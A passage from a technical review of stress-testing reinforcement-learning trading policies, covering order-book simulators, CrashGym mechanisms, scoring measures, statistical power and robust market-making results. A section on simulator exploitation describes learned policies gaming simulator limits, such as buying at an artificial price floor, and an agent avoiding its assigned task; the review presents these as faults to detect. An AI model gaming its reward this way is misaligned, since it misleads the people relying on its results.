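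The policy had the highest return, but the imitation baseline had a smaller drawdown and a higher Sharpe ratio. The reinforcement learning baseline had almost the same results as buying and holding, so it adds little to the comparison. Much of the policy's protection may come from holding less of the fund. Keeping half the money in cash would roughly halve the drawdown of buying and holding, and the policy earned 12.2% in rising markets when the fund earned 18.6%. A baseline with a fixed share in cash would show how much the policy's timing contributed.

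These backtests don't test liquidity. Zhang and Yu acknowledge that the simulator has no order book or market makers. They also fitted the price network only to historical prices, which don't show how far an extra order would have moved the price.

### Generative order-book models

A generative order-book model works much like a language model. It takes a sequence of recent order messages, predicts the next one, and repeats. The policy's orders join the sequence, so they can affect everything the model generates afterwards without anyone programming a reaction.

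A separate engine has to apply these messages to an order book. Many research groups use JAX-LOB, which can run many order books in parallel on graphics processors. JAX-LOB matches orders but doesn't generate them, so whether the market reacts depends on the source of the messages. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reports that JAX-LOB sometimes treats a large order as a trade plus a new limit order, which merges a price move across several levels into a single update. This distorts the price response just after a market order.

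Nagy and colleagues compared five models on Alphabet shares and, where possible, Intel shares. LOBS5, a model with 35 million parameters trained on data from 2022, performed best. Its price response to individual Alphabet orders differed from the real one by an average of 2.45 ticks, compared with 126 ticks for the much larger RWKV-6. All the models' errors grew during the simulations because each mistake became part of the input for later predictions.

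A trading policy usually places many orders, so Nigmatulin and colleagues tested how five generative models respond to 100 orders in a row. They used five Nasdaq stocks, training the models on data from 2022 to 2025 and testing them on data from January 2026. Their results for AMD show how far the models are from real markets.

| Measure | Real markets | Five generative models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exponent on order size | About 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.93 |
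| Constant in the impact law | About 0.5 | 2.2 to 8.6 |
| Share of peak impact left long after trading ends | About 50% | 88% to 136% |

An order four times as large moves the price twice as far if the exponent is 0.5, and 3.6 times as far if it is 0.93. The 100 orders moved the price by 17 to 70 basis points in the generative models, but by at most 11 in any of the simpler markets. The price then kept moving in the same direction in four of the five models. It fell back in the fifth, but that model's price tended to drift down by 127 ticks even with no added orders, so the fall probably wasn't a recovery.

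The price changes come partly from the models reacting to the added orders, not only from those orders using up the book. Nigmatulin and colleagues repeated each run with the added orders hidden from the model. For every model and stock, peak impact was at least three times larger when the orders were visible to the model.

Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that current models are unsuitable for training agents that execute large orders. A policy trained in one would learn to trade too little, and training would not reward it for letting the market recover between orders. They tentatively blame the models' short memory, since they take in at most 4,000 messages at a time and a large order in AMD spans 40,000. But the models with 4,000-message windows failed the same tests as those with 500-message windows, so there is no direct evidence yet that more memory will help.

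It's also unclear how these models behave in a shock. Their training data cover the tariff shock of April 2025, but the test month doesn't include a comparable event. For Electronic Arts, the one stock missing from the training data, the impact constant rose to between 12 and 50. That is some reason for concern, because a crash may differ from the training data as much as a new stock does.

### Adding mechanisms in stages

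A crude market with adjustable mechanisms can be more useful for a stress test than a realistic one without them. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a market, built to test language-model agents rather than trading policies. Before a crash, the agents choose whether to make a leveraged trader cut its position or to post a standing bid. The experiments measure whether the agents choose better after trying out these interventions in a copy of the market. Lu and colleagues have not yet released the code, but the published rules are simple enough for someone to rebuild the market around a trading policy.

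An episode has 96 steps. A market maker offers to buy and sell at 40 price levels on each side, and at step 8 an outside account sells 160 to 240 lots. The basic version includes little else besides random trading. The simulator can then add mechanisms one after another.

The first is persistent impact. After the outside account sells $x$ lots, the market maker lowers the center of its quotes by $40x/D_0$ ticks, where $D_0$ is the initial depth of the ten best bids. If the account sells 200 lots into a depth of 400, the quotes fall by 20 ticks, on a starting price of 10,000.

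The second is withdrawal of depth. The market maker sets the quantity at each price level by the rule

$$Q_t=\bar Q\,\max\left\{0.25,\;1-\frac{\beta u_t}{\kappa}\right\}$$

$\bar Q$ is the normal quantity, $\beta$ is the strength of withdrawal, and $\kappa$ sets how much stress the market maker tolerates. The stress $u_t$ is the distance of the mid price below its level before the shock, plus the size of its latest move, both in half-ticks. If the price is 10 ticks below its old level and has just moved by 5 ticks, the stress is 30. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 40$, the rule gives 1 − 0.8 × 30/40, so 40% of depth remains, and a level that normally holds 40 lots holds 16. At a stress of 37.5, depth reaches its floor of 25%, and further price falls don't reduce it.

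The third is forced selling by a trader who has borrowed to buy. Suppose the trader starts with 104,000 in cash, buys 200 lots at 10,000, and must hold equity of at least 5% of the position's value. A fall of 25 ticks reduces the trader's equity to 99,000, which is below the required 99,750 and forces a sale. If the liquidation strength is 0.5, the trader sells half the position, or 100 lots. This sale uses up two price levels and part of a third when each level holds 40 lots, but six levels and part of a seventh when each holds only 16, so the price falls much further in the thinner market.

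Because the mechanisms interact, a tester should add them one at a time, then start again from the full market and remove them one at a time. If forced selling adds little to the policy's loss by itself but a lot after market depth has fallen, the policy is vulnerable to the combination of the two.

CrashGym's withdrawal rule never widens the spread or empties the book. A policy that has learned to stop trading when spreads widen would get no signal to stop, and one that needs to sell would always find some buyers. The rule can't reproduce the wide spreads of the Treasury market in March 2020. A tester could fix both problems by making the spread grow with $u_t$ and lowering the floor to zero.

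Depth in CrashGym also drops on a fixed schedule. Each level holds 400 lots from step 1 to step 7 but only 24 to 56 from step 8 onwards, regardless of stress. A drop to 40 lots is a 90% fall before the withdrawal rule has any effect, so the market doesn't stay liquid even with that rule turned off.

The last stage adds a trader that gradually shifts between two strategies depending on which would have made more money. Lu and colleagues tested whether this shifting affects the choice of intervention. In 47 of 48 cases, the intervention that did better in the market without shifting also did better in the market with it. The same check works for trading policies. The tester can leave out a mechanism if it changes neither the ranking of the policies nor whether their losses are acceptable.

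### Checking realism

The most common check compares the statistics of simulated and real markets. Yao and colleagues looked for several well-known regularities: returns have fat tails, past returns are little help in predicting the direction of the next one, and large moves tend to follow large moves. Their comparisons used order-book data for three stocks from a single day in 2012.

LOB-Bench compares whole distributions of real and simulated data, including those of the spread, depth and time between orders. One of its measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the spread is one tick 70% of the time in real data and 60% in the simulation, and two ticks otherwise, the distance is 0.1. The benchmark also trains a neural network to distinguish real order books from generated ones, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. On Alphabet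 data this network scored 0.83. It scored about 1 against an older parametric model.

Another check is to measure the market's impact curve. A tester can follow the procedure that Nigmatulin and colleagues used:

1. Start many runs from the same recorded market conditions, and add a series of buy orders.
2. Repeat the runs with sell orders of the same size.
3. Subtract the price change in the sell runs from the change in the buy runs, and halve the result.
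4. Continue the simulation after the last order, and record how much of the impact fades.
5. Repeat the runs with the orders hidden from the other traders, to separate their reaction from the mechanical effect of using up the book.

Step 3 removes any drift that affects both sets of runs equally. If the price falls by 107 ticks in the buy runs and by 147 in the sell runs, the drift is −127 ticks and the impact is 20 ticks. The runs should start from many different days. With fewer than five days, the confidence intervals were often too narrow, containing the full-sample estimate only 40% to 68% of the time.

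The most relevant check for a stress test is whether the simulated market reacts realistically to a known shock. Yao and colleagues added a trader that suddenly places large sell orders. In a realistic market, the price should fall and then partly recover, while market makers widen their spreads and move their quotes away from the selling. A stricter check would recreate the E-mini selling of 6 May 2010 and compare the fall and recovery in price and depth with what happened that day. A tester who adjusts the simulator to reproduce one episode should then check it on another.

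A simulator can match calm-day statistics very well and still be useless in a crash. Plain replay is the clearest example, because it uses real data but doesn't react to the policy at all. Among the simulated markets that do react, realism scores were also a poor guide to how realistic the impact was. Markets with more realistic statistics tended to have less realistic impact exponents for Microsoft shares, but more realistic ones for Alphabet.

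Calm data may also contain almost no information about the settings that matter in a crash. For example, suppose two markets use the CrashGym rule all day with a scale of 40, but with withdrawal strengths of 0.05 and 1. On a calm day, with a stress of 2, they keep 99.75% and 95% of their depth, a difference that ordinary variation in depth could easily hide. At a stress of 30, they keep 96% and 25%. The tester needs data from stressed days to choose between the two strengths, and without it should run the policy at both.

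### Signs that a policy is exploiting the simulator

A learned policy can earn high rewards from features that exist only in the simulator. In ABIDES-MARL, for example, Cheridito and colleagues kept prices between 50% and 150% of the asset's true value to keep the calculations stable. With 20 market makers and linear rules for all agents, prices closed half of their gap to the true value within two to four steps. When the agents could use any policy that their neural networks could represent, the informed trader instead often pushed the price to the bottom of the allowed range and kept it there. Cheridito and colleagues attribute this to agents exploiting predictable behavior and boundary effects.

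A policy that had to buy 1,000 shares then exploited the same limit. In one configuration, the price started at 700 and could not fall below 500. The policy waited for the price to reach this floor and then bought. It paid 28.6% less than the starting price, with a standard deviation of 0.0% across 30 runs. Since 500 is 28.6% below 700, it must have bought practically all the shares at the floor. No real market guarantees such a floor, so the saving is not evidence of the policy's skill.

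The market makers' reward may have contributed to the problem. It depends only on how each market maker's price compares with the average price, so their rewards always add up to zero. As a group, they lose nothing when the price is far from the asset's true value.

Several other signs should make a tester suspicious:

- Results sit exactly at a built-in limit or hardly vary between runs. Move the limit and check whether the results move with it.
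- Profits are implausibly large. In Zhu and colleagues' market, agents trained only on bubbles earned an average of 98.8% of their starting cash in one simulated day. The reward valued their holdings at the mid price, so they never had to find a buyer. Recalculate the profit after selling everything into the order book.
- Very simple strategies also make money. Without any added orders, the AMD price in the generative models drifted by between +9 and −251 ticks per run, so a policy could profit just by betting on a fall. Test strategies that always buy, always sell short, or buy and immediately sell.
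- The policy's timing follows the simulator's schedule. A policy trained in CrashGym could learn to sell everything at step 7, just before depth drops. Vary the time of the shock.
- The policy avoids its task. In two of the ABIDES-MARL configurations, the trader who had to buy 1,000 shares bought none. Report how much of each order the policy completed.
- The policy's advantage depends on opponents that can't respond. Cheridito and colleagues retrained the buyer while the other agents stayed fixed, and its costs fell in seven of the twelve configurations with unrestricted policies. Let the other agents learn again, then repeat the test.

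If the tester finds an exploit, the simulator needs fixing before the policy is retrained. Restricting the policy instead, as the linear rules did, can hide the problem and may also prevent the policy from learning a useful response to a shock. Running the finished policy in a second kind of market also helps, because an exploit that depends on one simulator's rules is unlikely to work in another.

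## Running the test and scoring the result

Once a tester trusts the market model enough to use it, they can run the policy and score the results. They have to make most of the choices that affect the score before the first run, because a tester who picks the baseline or the pass mark afterwards can make almost any policy look good.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy, including the code that turns market data into its inputs, its order limits, and whether it draws its actions at random or always takes its preferred one.
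2. Write down the scenarios, the number of runs, the measures and the pass marks, and date the document.
3. Choose the baseline policies, and connect them to the same simulator with the same costs.
4. Run every policy on the same random draws.
5. Report the result of every scenario, along with failed runs and any departure from the plan.

Input scaling is the easiest part of step 1 to forget. A policy normally receives each market reading as a number of standard deviations from its training average. If the spread averaged 10 basis points in training with a standard deviation of 2, a stressed spread of 30 reaches the policy as 10, far outside its training range. If the test code recalculates the average from the stressed data, the same spread becomes roughly 0, and the policy trades as if the day were normal. Lucius and colleagues avoid this in their hedging study by calculating the scaling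 from the training data only.

To pass, a selling policy might have to sell at least 95% of the order by the deadline in every scenario, and lose no more than 60 basis points on average over the worst 10% of runs in each. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies of trading agents built on language models, recommends fixing the capital, the benchmark, the main score and the permitted tuning before the final test.

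The test also needs a rule for scoring failed runs, because a policy is most likely to produce an invalid order, or none, when market conditions are most unusual. Dropping those runs removes some of the worst results. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, keeps them and treats a missing trading decision as a decision to hold. This is a fair penalty in a liquidity shock, since a seller that sends no order still owns the position.

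### Baselines and the 120-market test

How good a policy looks depends heavily on what the tester compares it with. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, ran a trading agent in 120 synthetic markets that differed in volatility, trends, jumps and fat tails. The paper is mainly about language-model agents, but the agent in this test follows fixed rules. It trades on momentum and news signals, and a risk gate cuts back any position above a limit. Xue compared it with an equal-weight buy-and-hold portfolio and with the same agent with the gate switched off.

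| Comparator | Difference in total return | Markets where the gated agent earned more | Difference in maximum drawdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buy and hold | +0.153 | 84% | 0.243 smaller |
| Same agent without the gate | −0.045 | 23% | 0.015 smaller |

A difference of 0.153 is 15.3 percentage points of return. Both return differences are statistically significant, so the first row alone would support using the agent, while the second alone would support removing its gate. The gate also reduced rejected orders by 38 per market and raised the fill rate by 20 percentage points, benefits that returns don't show.

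The average over all 120 markets does not show the result for the 30 with crisis-level volatility, which matter most for a stress test. In those markets, the lead over buy and hold was only 0.049, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.046 to 0.144, so it could easily be zero.

A simple momentum rule would probably have been a harder baseline than either. In a smaller run of the same benchmark, an agent using only the momentum signal returned 0.426 and the full agent 0.423. The lead over buy and hold may therefore come more from trends in the synthetic markets than from the agent's design. On real prices for the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether from 2021 to 2026, buy and hold returned 0.143, the gated agent 0.136, and the ungated version 0.075. But the ungated version had the highest average return when Xue divided the same data into four overlapping two-year windows.

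A stress test should normally compare the policy with a fixed schedule such as TWAP, the simplest rule that uses the policy's main signal, and the policy without its newest component. Doing nothing is a useful baseline for a portfolio agent or a market maker, but not for a seller with a deadline. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) also runs a random trader in the same simulator, which shows how much unskilled trading gains or loses there.

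### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How severe are the losses? | Average loss and CVaR in each scenario | Valuing leftover positions at the mid price |
| Does the policy get trapped? | Peak inventory, and share of the order unsold at the deadline | Averaging long and short positions together |
| How long does the damage last? | Time until inventory and quoting return to their normal range | Leaving out runs that never recover |
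| Does it respect its limits? | Share of runs with a breach, and the largest breach | Ignoring orders that an outside control blocked |
| Could another policy have done better? | Regret against the best feasible action | Comparing with a policy that knows the future |

Average inventory can hide large positions because long and short positions cancel out. Chen and colleagues report the signed average of end-of-day inventory, which was 0.01 units for one market maker under price stress. Every run could have ended flat, or half could have ended 50 units long and half 50 units short. Peak absolute inventory separates the two cases.

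Recovery times have a similar problem. Suppose four of ten runs recover in five minutes and the other six have not recovered when the simulation ends after an hour. The average recovery time among the runs that recovered is five minutes, but the useful result is that 60% did not recover within the hour.

A policy can record zero breaches because something else enforces the limit. In Xue's three-seed benchmark, the default risk gate cut back 143 decisions per run on average. Testers should count these interventions, since they show what the policy would have done without the gate.

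Regret is the gap between the policy's result and the best result any policy could have achieved with the same information. In a severe shock, a seller may lose 210 basis points when the best feasible policy would lose 200, a regret of 10. In a mild shock, the seller may lose 60 when the best feasible policy would lose 5, a regret of 55. The severe loss matters more to the owner of the money, but a developer has more room to improve the policy in the mild shock.

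The reference policy must not know the future. A seller that knew the price was about to fall would sell everything in the first second, and losing to it says little about a policy's skill. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, built a fairer reference for a supply-chain simulation in which agents restock a warehouse for 26 weeks. Their reference policy receives the same weekly data as the agent, estimates the hidden problems from it, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. They score an agent by how much of the gap it closes between this reference and a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs:

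$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{reference}}}$$

In one simulated world, the simple rule cost \$9,101, the reference \$6,932 and the agent \$8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26. The reference has an advantage because it uses the true probabilities of each problem, while the agent has only a description in words. However, the reference is not perfectly optimal, and agents beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs.

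An order book is too complex for such an exact calculation. A tester can instead run a few simple policies on separate draws of each scenario and use the one with the best average as the reference. Regret measured this way is approximate. It will be too high if knowing the scenario in advance is a large advantage, and too low if none of the simple policies performs well.

### When ratios mislead

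A Sharpe ratio can rise while profit falls. Chen and colleagues compared a standard learned market maker with one trained for robustness, which they selected by its Sharpe ratio on validation data. When fills became scarce in their simulation, the robust version had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7, compared with 27.4 for the standard version, but its average profit was 384, compared with 429. On 2019 data for Tesla shares, the robust version had a higher Sharpe ratio (4.74, compared with 1.56) but a lower profit (693, compared with 3,298).

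The usual defence of the Sharpe ratio, that a firm can trade the steadier policy in larger size, is weaker in a liquidity shock. Order books are thinner then, and a market maker cannot increase its fills at will. For Tesla, the steadier policy would need 4.8 times the size to earn the same profit, which might work in a deep market.

Higher costs can also raise the Sharpe ratio. Suppose a policy trades ten units on busy days and none on quiet days, and there are equal numbers of each. Before fees, it earns 20 on busy days and 4 on quiet days, so the mean is 12, the standard deviation is 8, and the daily ratio is 1.5. A fee of 1 per unit cuts earnings on busy days to 10. The mean falls to 7 and the standard deviation to 3, so the ratio rises to 2.33. A tester who plots only the Sharpe ratio against fees could wrongly conclude that higher fees help the policy.

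When a policy loses money on average, higher volatility improves its Sharpe ratio. An average loss of 100 gives a ratio of −2 if the standard deviation is 50, but −0.5 if it is 200. Chen and colleagues' results for MKC, a less liquid share, include a mild real example from 2020. One policy lost 610 on average and another lost 669, yet the first had a slightly worse Sharpe ratio, −0.74 against −0.73.

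Testers also like to report the share of normal performance that a policy keeps under stress. This number is meaningless when normal performance is close to zero. A policy that earns 0.2 basis points in a normal market and loses 1 under stress keeps −500%, while one that earns 20 and then loses 10 keeps −50%. The first looks ten times worse, although its stressed loss is a tenth as large. Chen and colleagues report absolute changes in such cases, and testers should do so in all cases.

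Deb and Krishnan's skill score has the same problem. In one of their 50 simulated worlds, the simple rule cost less than the reference, so they could not calculate a score. In three more, the gap was under \$700, so small differences in cost changed the score a lot. They therefore also report how many times each agent cost less than the simple rule, which doesn't require dividing by that gap.

The order of calculation also matters, because averaging returns across runs first can hide volatility. If one run returns 3 and then −1, and another returns −1 and then 3, each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.5. Averaging the two runs first gives returns of 1 and then 1, which have no volatility. *Herculean* calculates each measure within a run and then averages across runs.

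### Combining scenarios into one score

The following made-up results, in basis points, show how much the choice of summary can matter.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal market | 12 | 6 |
| Wide spread | 4 | 2 |
| Thin book | 2 | −4 |
| One-sided fills | −3 | −8 |
| Trading halt | −40 | −15 |
| Equal-weight average | −5.0 | −3.8 |
| Worst scenario | −40 | −15 |

Policy A does better in four of the five scenarios, but B has the better average and worst case. If the tester adds two near-copies of the thin-book scenario, the averages become −3.0 for A and −3.9 for B, and the ranking reverses. Adding copies doesn't change the worst case, which is a good reason to prefer it as the headline score. If the weights reflect how often each market occurs, with 96% for the normal market and 1% for each of the others, A scores 11.2 and B scores 5.5. These scores estimate expected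 profit, and the stress scenarios barely affect them.

Deb and Krishnan's results also depend on how the types of world are weighted. GPT-5.4 had an average skill of 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.49. But Deb and Krishnan deliberately included more worlds with overlapping problems, 23 of the 50, and GPT-5.4 did especially well on those. Weighting the three types equally gives GPT-5.4 0.54 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.52, which is nearly a tie.

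A reasonable way to get a headline score is to compute the CVaR within each scenario and then take the worst. Pooling all runs first can produce a CVaR that reflects only one scenario. With five scenarios of 200 runs each, the worst 10% of the pool is 100 runs, and all of them could come from the trading halt. Hard limits should stay outside the score so that profits in one scenario cannot offset a breach in another.

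### How many runs are enough

A 10% CVaR estimate from 200 runs averages only the 20 worst results. Suppose a policy's results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 basis points. Its true CVaR is about −53 basis points, whether the results follow a normal distribution or a fat-tailed Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the results are normal, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 basis points and a 95% margin of error of about ±8. With the fat-tailed distribution, the margin is about ±14. A policy with a measured CVaR of −53 has therefore not clearly passed a limit of −60. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

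Rare breaches need even more. If the true breach rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no breach in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 breach-free runs, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The bound applies only to the distribution of scenarios that generated the runs, so breach-free runs of a simulated March 2020 put no limit on the breach rate in a sudden crash like that of 2010.

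With a limit of 1% and 300 runs, a tester can pass a policy that has no breaches and fail one that has seven or more. A result of one to six breaches is inconclusive. The written plan should include this third outcome, because otherwise whoever wants the policy deployed will tend to count it as a pass.

The formulas assume that runs are independent, but runs in a stress test often aren't. Ten starting times on each of 20 recorded days give 200 runs, but runs on the same day share a shock. If results within a day have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent ones. Duflot and Robineau handled this in RL-Exec by averaging each day's results into one score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such groups.

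Resampling also gives a confidence interval for measures that have no simple formula. The tester draws 20 days at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeps all ten runs from each, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the confidence interval. If results carry over from one day to the next, the tester should draw blocks of consecutive days. For simulated scenarios, the tester should draw whole scenarios.

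Resampling cannot make up for too few bad days. If all of the worst results come from two of the 20 days, about 12% of the resamples will contain neither day, and the policy will appear to have no serious losses in them. Intervals based on a few dozen units also tend to be too narrow. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* that, with 40 independent groups, a set of intervals designed to all contain their true values 95% of the time did so only 92% to 93% of the time.

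Testing many scenarios also raises the chance of a false positive. If a policy is no better than TWAP in any of 20 independent scenarios, tests at the 5% level will show a difference in at least one of them 64% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of scenarios corrects for this, so each of the 20 tests would use a 0.25% level.

### Paired runs

Running two policies on the same random draws removes most of the luck from the comparison. If both have a standard deviation of 30 basis points and their results have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

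$$\sqrt{30^2+30^2-2(0.9)(30)(30)}=13.4$$

With 200 runs per policy on shared scenarios, the standard error of the average difference is 0.95 basis points. With separate draws, it would be 3.0, and matching the paired test's precision would take 2,000 runs per policy. A true lead of 4 basis points over TWAP would be clear in the paired test but hard to distinguish from noise with separate draws. To compare CVaR, the tester should resample the shared scenarios, calculate each policy's CVaR from its own worst runs, and take the difference.

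Two runs with the same seed can still receive different random draws. In a reactive market, one policy may send an extra order that uses up a random number, which changes the noise in the rest of that run. *STOCKTAKE* avoids this by using the seed to fix every problem and every noisy reading for all 26 weeks before the agent acts. A trading simulator can come close to this by giving order arrivals, cancellations and price shocks separate random streams, each tied to the time step. The markets will still diverge as they react to the two policies, but that is part of what the test measures.

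Repeating runs reduces only the noise from rerunning the policy, not the noise from the choice of shocks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models, separating rerun noise from the noise due to the choice of test questions. It usually finds the rerun noise to be larger, so averaging repeated runs helps a lot. In a stress test based on four historical shocks, the choice of shocks is likely to be the larger source of noise. After a few hundred runs of each shock, most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the policy would perform in a shock that wasn't tested.

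### Variation between training seeds

All of these intervals describe one frozen network, and training with another seed would produce a different network. Lucius and colleagues trained three versions of their hedging policy, and the test Sharpe ratios averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.13. With only three versions, the 95% interval for the method's average Sharpe ratio runs from about 0.13 to 0.77.

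Developers who plan to deploy a particular network need to test that network, and results from networks trained the same way with different seeds are secondary. Those who claim that a training method makes policies safer need to train networks with many seeds and treat each seed as one observation. A firm that retrains its policy every month needs to stress test each new network, because two networks with equal profits in normal markets may have learned different responses to an empty order book.

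### Choosing settings on test results

Lucius and colleagues trained on data up to 2017, validated on 2018 and 2019, and tested from 2020 onwards. During training they kept the copy of the policy with the best validation Sharpe ratio, without using the test period. They then varied how often the policy could trade (every 15, 20 or 25 days) and an extra charge per trade (8, 10, 15 or 20 basis points). Of the 12 combinations, they chose 25 days and 8 basis points, partly because it gave "the most robust test Sharpe". Because they used test results to choose the setting, the reported test Sharpe ratio of 0.50 is no longer an independent check.

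The resulting bias is probably modest. A Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard error of about 0.5, but the 12 combinations are tested on the same four years of prices, so they share most of their error. If the errors had a correlation of 0.95, the best of 12 equally good settings would beat their average by about 0.18 through luck.

A bigger problem is that the trading cost was selected for the best result, along with the trading interval, even though the market sets that cost and the developer can't choose it. The selected charge, 8 basis points, is the lowest in the grid, so the stress test rests on a favourable assumption. The paper prints only the selected combination, so readers can't see how the policy did at 20 basis points. With the same 12 combinations, Lucius and colleagues could have picked the trading interval on validation data and reported the test results at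 all four charges.

Xu, Wang and colleagues describe FinMem, a language-model trading agent whose developers chose the risk setting that earned the highest return in the test period. The developers also repeated their runs five times and tested for significance, but neither step corrects for that choice. None of the 18 studies in the review corrected for the number of settings tried. The forex study, by contrast, has no held-out evidence because none of its reported experiments used the held-out period, which is therefore still available for a proper test.

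### Reused scenarios and held-back ones

Reusing stress scenarios makes their scores less reliable, just as reusing a test period does. A developer runs the test, finds a failure, changes the policy and runs the test again. The version with the best stress score is then ahead partly by luck, like the best of many backtests, and that part of its lead disappears on new random draws.

A policy can also overfit to the scenarios themselves, and new draws don't fix this. A developer who tunes on a shock that always starts at noon may get a policy that is cautious at noon. The earlier policy that stopped trading at three times the normal spread would pass every new draw from a scenario with a spread of 3.5 times normal, but still lose money when the spread was just under three times normal.

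Xu, Sun and colleagues measured how far an apparent improvement can shrink on new cases. They tested software agents rather than trading policies, splitting 80 tasks into 40 for discovery and 40 for confirmation and running each task twice. On the discovery tasks, adding a planning and checking step raised the success rate by 3.75 percentage points, or three extra successes in 80 runs. On the confirmation tasks, the gain was 0.0 points. The confirmation set was too small to rule out a useful benefit, so the procedure returned no claim. Xu, Sun and colleagues also warn that running more seeds on the same tasks does not replace testing on new ones.

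For a trading policy, the held-back set should contain whole scenarios that differ from those in the tuning set in their timing, order of events and combination of settings. For example, a developer could tune on the crashes of 2010 and March 2020 and hold back the October 2025 crash. Someone other than the developer should keep the held-back scenarios and run the frozen policy on them once. If the policy fails and the developer uses the details to fix it, those scenarios become part of the tuning set, and the next version needs new held-back scenarios.

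Historical shocks with good order-book data will run out quickly under this rule, while simulated scenarios are easier to replace. Deb and Krishnan generate new worlds from random seeds and classify them by type of stress before any agent runs, so nobody can pick them to suit a particular agent. But new scenarios from the same simulator share its flaws, so at least one recorded episode, or a second kind of simulator, is worth saving for the final run.

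## What tests of shock-resistant training have found

Developers train robust policies to limit losses in bad markets and expect them to earn somewhat less in calm ones. Chen and colleagues measured both effects for a learned market maker, using a simulated market and real data from four stocks, some of it from the weeks after 1 March 2020.

### Five simulated stresses

Chen and colleagues fitted their simulator separately to each of 494 days of Apple order data and defined the calm market by the median value of each setting. A simulated day has 390 one-minute steps. At each step, the policy sets its two quotes and the share of incoming orders to trade with, up to 1%. All training and validation took place in the calm market. Each stress test replaces a few settings with the 10th or 90th percentile of their daily values for Apple.

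| Stress | Main change | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Price stress | Typical one-minute price move | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Price stress | Market spread | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| Liquidity dry-out | Buy orders per minute at midday | 26 | 13 |
| Liquidity dry-out | Sell orders per minute at midday | 29 | 14 |
| Buy imbalance | Buy orders per minute at midday | 26 | 67 |
| Sell imbalance | Sell orders per minute at midday | 29 | 67 |
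| Poor fills | Chance that an order 8 cents from the mid price fills within a minute | 82% | 31% |

Apple's stock reached values like these on about one day in ten, so the stresses are mild compared with the 90% fall in Treasury depth in March 2020. The dry-out leaves the spread, volatility and fill formula at their calm values, so it is more like a slow trading day than a liquidity shock, when orders usually arrive faster and mainly on one side. The price stress uses the 90th percentile of every price setting, including the average return, so the price drifts upwards by close to 2% a day instead of crashing.

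### The two controls

During training, neural networks forecast the next minute's price change, order counts, order sizes and spread. A standard policy learns to do well under these forecasts, while a robust policy learns to do well under the worst distribution within a set distance of them. Chen and colleagues measure this distance by the cost of turning one distribution into the other. If the forecast is 30 orders, moving a tenth of the probability to 10 orders costs 0.1 × 20 = 2. Their version, the Sinkhorn distance, adds an entropy term:

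$$W_\delta(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\left\{\int c(x,y)\,d\gamma(x,y)+\delta\,H(\gamma\mid P\otimes\nu)\right\}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan for moving probability from outcomes $x$ under $P$ to outcomes $y$ under $Q$, and $c$ is the cost of each move. $H$ is relative entropy, which penalises plans that concentrate on a few outcomes, and $\nu$ is the distribution that supplies the candidate outcomes. A Sinkhorn set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the forecast. Unlike a set limited by relative entropy alone, it can include distributions that give probability to events the forecast rules out, as long as $\nu$ covers those events.

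The training has two controls: "uncertainty tolerance", $\bar\varepsilon$, determines how much uncertainty the set allows, and "action robustness", $\delta$, is meant to determine how cautiously the policy responds. The algorithm scatters candidate outcomes around each forecast outcome, more widely when $\delta$ is larger. The adversary then weights each candidate in proportion to $\exp(-g/\lambda\delta)$, where $g$ is the immediate reward plus the expected future reward, so more harmful candidates get more weight. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ so that the relative entropy of this reweighting averages at most $\bar\varepsilon/\delta$.

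When $\delta=1$ and $\bar\varepsilon=4$, that limit is 4, which lets the adversary put all the weight on the worst 1.8% of candidates. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is reduced to 0.0001, the adversary can change a typical weight by only about 1.4%.

Chen and colleagues found that $\delta$ affects the policy's quotes far more than $\bar\varepsilon$. Raising $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1 steadied the policy's inventory even with $\bar\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, while raising $\bar\varepsilon$ to 4 with $\delta$ at 0.1 changed little. They conclude that the response to uncertainty matters more than the amount allowed. But an adversary has almost no power when $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, so much of the change probably comes from the scatter, which amounts to adding random noise to the forecasts. Training on noisy forecasts with no adversary would be an easy way to check this.

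### Results in the simulated market

Chen and colleagues selected two robust policies using validation data, one by average profit and one by Sharpe ratio. The table compares the Sharpe-selected policy ($\bar\varepsilon=4$, $\delta=1$) with the standard one. The Sharpe ratios use daily profit and are not annualised. The last two columns give estimates of the 10% CVaR, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations by assuming that profits are normally distributed.

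| Market | Profit, standard | Profit, robust | Sharpe, standard | Sharpe, robust | Worst 10%, standard | Worst 10%, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm | 1,885 | 1,845 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 1,799 | 1,776 |
| Price stress | 1,899 | 1,847 | 12.2 | 14.8 | 1,625 | 1,628 |
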